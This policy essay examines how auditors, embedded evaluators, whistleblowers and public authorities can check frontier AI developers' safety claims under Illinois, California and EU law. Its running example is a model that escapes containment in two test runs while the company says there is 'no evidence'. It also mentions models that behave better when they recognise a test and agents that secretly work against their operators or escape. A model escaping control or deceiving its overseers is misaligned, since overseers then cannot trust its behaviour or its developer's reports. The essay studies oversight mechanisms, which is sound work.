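Auditors, outside evaluators, employees and public authorities can all check a developer's claims, but none can check everything. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, mainly to find out whether a company followed its own procedures. Evaluators from METR now work inside Anthropic and can publish findings the company dislikes, though no US law requires Anthropic to let them in. Employees have good legal protection if they report a misleading briefing to a government agency, but much less if they tell an outside evaluator. Public authorities can force a company to answer, but they need to know what to ask for.

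### Illinois' annual audit

California and New York require developers to follow their safety frameworks, but neither state has a clear way to verify that they do, according to the law firm Akerman. Illinois will have one under SB 315, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A company that later becomes large has 90 days before the duty begins.

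The Illinois General Assembly included some rules to keep auditors independent of developers. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on what it finds. The auditor must also have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. But the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to rehire it, so an auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed.

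A developer must show its auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require them to read the material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare a 100-page framework with hundreds of test records.

The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and explain how the auditor did the work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Officials can ask for the report, but the act entitles them only to a version "with redactions", so they may see no more than the public does.

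The main limitation is the audit's scope. According to METR, the auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework and published the required reports, but not whether its models are safe. If a framework requires 200 standard containment runs before a release, an auditor who finds records of all 200 can report that the company complied without asking whether 200 were enough. But if she finds the two escapes in the extended runs, she should at least ask why the transparency report doesn't mention them.

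The audit could be broader than METR's description suggests. The act calls for an audit of compliance with "this Section", which also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore reasonably compare some of the company's briefings with its test logs. Companies will probably argue for the narrower reading, and the act doesn't specify how auditors should check a spoken statement. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor needn't check directly whether the company reported every incident.

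### California's rules for auditors

CIO Dive reported that Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026. The bills are meant to help people tell a competent, independent auditor from a bad one, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 creates a kind of official recognition for auditors. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider an auditor's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and dependence on the company being assessed. That company may pay the auditor market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also develop suspension procedures that take account of material misrepresentations in auditors' reports.

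A developer may still want a recognised auditor, because under the act an audit that follows one of the identified standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The audit isn't conclusive, so a company can't use it as a complete defence. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls this framework for independent assessments the first in the nation.

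AB 1405 is stricter. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit it covers without first joining a public register, according to the official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People will be able to report auditors' misconduct to the state, which can remove them from the register. Auditors also can't retaliate against their employees for whistleblowing.

Before passing the bill, legislators weakened one of its protections. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars the auditor from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore complete a favourable audit and immediately apply for a job with the developer.

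### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on whether it matters who picks the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many polluting factories to have environmental audits. Factories there traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. For two years, they moved 233 randomly chosen factories to a new system and left 240 on the old one.

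The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the factory.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they were making up numbers that would let factories pass. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count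 on passing the audit regardless.

Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one. This suggests that the old system's problem was its incentives rather than a shortage of honest auditors. But the experiment can't establish which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all the changes at once.

Illinois and California have adopted very little of that package. They forbid a developer to pay an auditor more for a good result, but the developer can still hire a more accommodating auditor the next year. Illinois could fix this without spending public money. It already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running the act, so it could charge them for audits too, choose the auditors itself and pay a second team to recheck a sample of the first team's conclusions.

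Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI than in Gujarat. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions and compare the number with a legal limit, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company has "substantially complied" with a vague framework. Few people can audit a frontier developer, and some of them have worked for one. With so few auditors, rechecking their work may be more useful than assigning them at random.

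### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can test a model themselves instead of checking whether the company followed its procedures. Companies have allowed some outside testing for years. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models before release. METR notes that companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice should also bring in external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough.

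External testing usually takes place shortly before release, which may be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A test of the finished model also reveals little about how well the company monitors its internal models, and a model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from more demand for embedded evaluators, but its argument fits the incidents of 2026 well, since several happened during the companies' own testing.

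On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. They have since kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic gave METR such access in October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The exception for privileged information could matter a lot for checking briefings, because it may cover a lawyer's comments on a draft talking point.

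OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to test whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to consultancy than to public oversight.

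Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because evaluators get the access each project needs instead of an employee's general access. This matters for disclosure because an evaluator with a fixed assignment can answer the question in her contract but is less likely to find the 50 extended runs that nobody mentioned.

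Apollo Research's preferred method comes closer to checking a briefing. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. If a developer claimed that its model never leaves the test environment, the evaluator would look for runs in which it did and publish the result.

### Can an evaluator contradict the company?

Who can check a developer's claims depends on the contract between the developer and the evaluator. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared losing trade secrets. The agreements that followed give some evaluators much more freedom than others.

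| Evaluator | Does it need approval to publish? | What can the company remove? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No | Narrowly defined material; METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Yes, at present | Anything, since it has to approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | It plans to publish two reports, subject to conditions | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

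If evaluators learned about the two escapes in the containment example, METR could presumably publish the number of escapes at Anthropic, even if the company removed the details of how the model got out. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, couldn't publish a similar discovery without permission. Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after this review.

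If Apollo found the escapes in the logs, it could report them, subject to redactions. If an engineer mentioned them over lunch, Apollo would have to confirm them independently or get OpenAI's formal confirmation before reporting them. OpenAI could refuse, but Apollo could then disclose the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions. This rule keeps gossip about OpenAI out of Apollo's reports, but it also makes an engineer's testimony less useful when the records are incomplete.

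Even a small redaction can remove information readers would want. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested one of its openly available models. METR wanted to describe differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, to help explain how the company had responded to a request for clearer risk thresholds. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR removed it and disclosed the removal in a note. METR's conclusions didn't change, but readers couldn't learn from the review what OpenAI had revised.

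The reported terms concern publication, not testimony, so it is less clear what an evaluator may tell a legislature. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has spoken about misaligned AI in the US Senate, but it is unclear whether evaluators could answer a legislator's question about confidential test results. They can at least repeat in a hearing anything they have already published.

Money could also make evaluators less willing to contradict a company. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the developer. Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would remove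 one source of pressure.

But an evaluator with its own funding still needs the developer to grant it access. A company might choose a more lenient evaluator after a critical report, as factories could in Gujarat. Removing METR right after a damaging report would attract attention, though, and METR could publish its objections. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a way for the company to be accountable for decisions when it can't publish all the evidence behind them. That will work best if outsiders can see when an evaluator has lost access and why.

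### What employees may report

An employee who ran the tests already has access to the results, and she may notice a misleading sentence before the committee does. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

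The public doesn't know enough about these conversations to judge who is right, but the case exposes a gap in the law. SB 53 and the main whistleblower section of SB 315 protect reports to certain officials and colleagues, but not to evaluators. An employee could therefore lose her protection by giving accurate information to an evaluator, even when the evaluator is the person best able to understand it.

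| | California's SB 53 and general employment law | Illinois' SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Risk staff who report a catastrophic danger; any California-based employee who reports a breach of the law | Risk staff who report either; other employees through the state's Whistleblower Act | Workers whose contracts come under EU law |
| Whom they may tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers or suitable colleagues about a danger; government or police about a breach | The attorney general, the state's emergency agency, federal authorities, managers or suitable colleagues; possibly the press | The company or the authorities, including the AI Office; the public in limited cases |
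| Does a misleading briefing count? | Yes, if it breaks SB 53's ban | Yes, if it breaks the similar ban | Yes, if it breaks the AI Act, for example in answer to a formal request |

The protection for reporting a breach matters most for briefings. Suppose a communications officer discovers that her colleagues knew about the two escapes when they wrote "no evidence". She probably doesn't count as risk staff, but METR explains that any California-based employee can report a suspected breach of SB 53 to a government agency. She is protected if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, even if a court later finds that it spoke in good faith. If her colleagues' statement has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, she would have to find another law that it broke.

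Illinois may go further. Its amended Whistleblower Act will protect any employee who discloses a breach of SB 315 in good faith, and doesn't limit whom the employee may tell. METR thinks this may protect disclosures to journalists or the public. If so, the Act should also protect disclosures to evaluators, but relying on this before a court has ruled would be risky.

Large developers in Illinois must also let risk staff report concerns anonymously inside the company and send those staff monthly updates. Officers and directors see the reports every quarter, but a report accusing one of them doesn't go to that person. The act exempts employees' reports "under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. Legislators should correct this small error, since somebody might otherwise try to obtain a report that identifies its author.

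In Europe, the Whistleblowing Directive lets people report to an authority without telling their employer first. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent. The AI Office accepts reports through an online tool. But a private remark that misleads a member of the European Parliament doesn't necessarily break the AI Act, so an employee who reports it may not be protected.

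None of the state laws clearly protects an employee who phones a congressional office. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who tell members or committees of Congress about breaches of federal law or failures to respond to substantial dangers from AI. A lie in a voluntary staff briefing may not be a federal crime, so an employee might have to report the danger the lie concealed instead. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill, so it will probably lapse in January.

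### Subpoenas, formal requests and government tests

A public authority can demand documents that a company wants to withhold. In Congress, a committee's majority normally controls its subpoenas, so Democrats will gain this power in January 2027. If a company defies a subpoena, a chamber can refer it for prosecution, but President Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. A civil lawsuit to enforce the subpoena is slower, and the committee could lose interest in the model before the suit ends.

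A subpoena's usefulness depends on its wording. A committee looking into containment should ask for the logs of every run in which anyone tested whether the model could leave its environment, and for all drafts of the talking points. California's dispute with OpenAI over its September subpoena suggests that even a formal demand can lead to a long argument about what the company must hand over.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its binding requests for information. If a company's answer isn't enough, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model and its source code. European officials can therefore check a company's account of its model, if they can find people capable of running the tests.

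American agencies have no comparable right to test a frontier model before its release and rely mainly on voluntary agreements. One proposal would create a federal AI Safety Board, which would reportedly get 45 days' access to a model before release. That is longer than the minimum of 20 business days, or about four weeks, that the EU's Code recommends for evaluators. With 45 days, a government team could repeat the extended containment runs many times instead of relying on the company's 50.

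A fixed period before release still has the weakness Apollo describes, because the company may already have used the model internally for months. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would address this with independent audits and "continuous" testing by the government and outside groups. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who would divide the work by expertise. National security officials might test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, and outside evaluators might test whether agents can deceive their operators and escape.

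None of this is close to becoming law. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that continuous independent evaluation was among the leading ideas in Congress, but that legislators hadn't agreed on what to include in a final bill.

### What a committee without technical staff can do

A committee can invite an independent expert to the same session as the company and let her respond to the company's claims. This doesn't require a new law or committee members who can read test logs. Australian courts do something similar when they have opposing experts give evidence together and question each other.

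The expert needs the company's written claims several days beforehand, with the number of runs and the settings for each result. She can then tell the committee what is missing. Even a statistician with no inside access would notice that the company reports "no evidence" without saying how many runs it did. An embedded evaluator could do more, because she might know about the extended runs. If the company's executive disagrees with the expert, the committee hears the disagreement while both are still in the room.

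Congressional committees can often get information from evaluators despite confidentiality agreements. A private agreement generally doesn't excuse a witness from answering a congressional subpoena, so a committee could issue a "friendly" subpoena to an evaluator who is willing to talk but has promised not to, and hear sensitive details in a closed session. Committees should use such subpoenas sparingly, since companies may give evaluators less access if they expect every secret to reach Congress.

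Committees can also borrow expertise. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, but the Government Accountability Office has technical staff and has already tested popular AI services. British select committees appoint specialist advisers for particular inquiries. An adviser who helps write the questions may be more useful than another witness, because the adviser can notice an evasive answer and pass a member a note before the member's five minutes of questioning run out.

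An expert can mislead a committee too. She may have worked for a rival, hope for a contract with the developer, or hold strong views about whether anyone should build such models. The committee should ask about these possible biases and, where possible, choose the expert without the company's help. It should also avoid treating both sides of every disagreement as equally credible. If the executive and the expert disagree about whether the model escaped, for example, someone can check the log.
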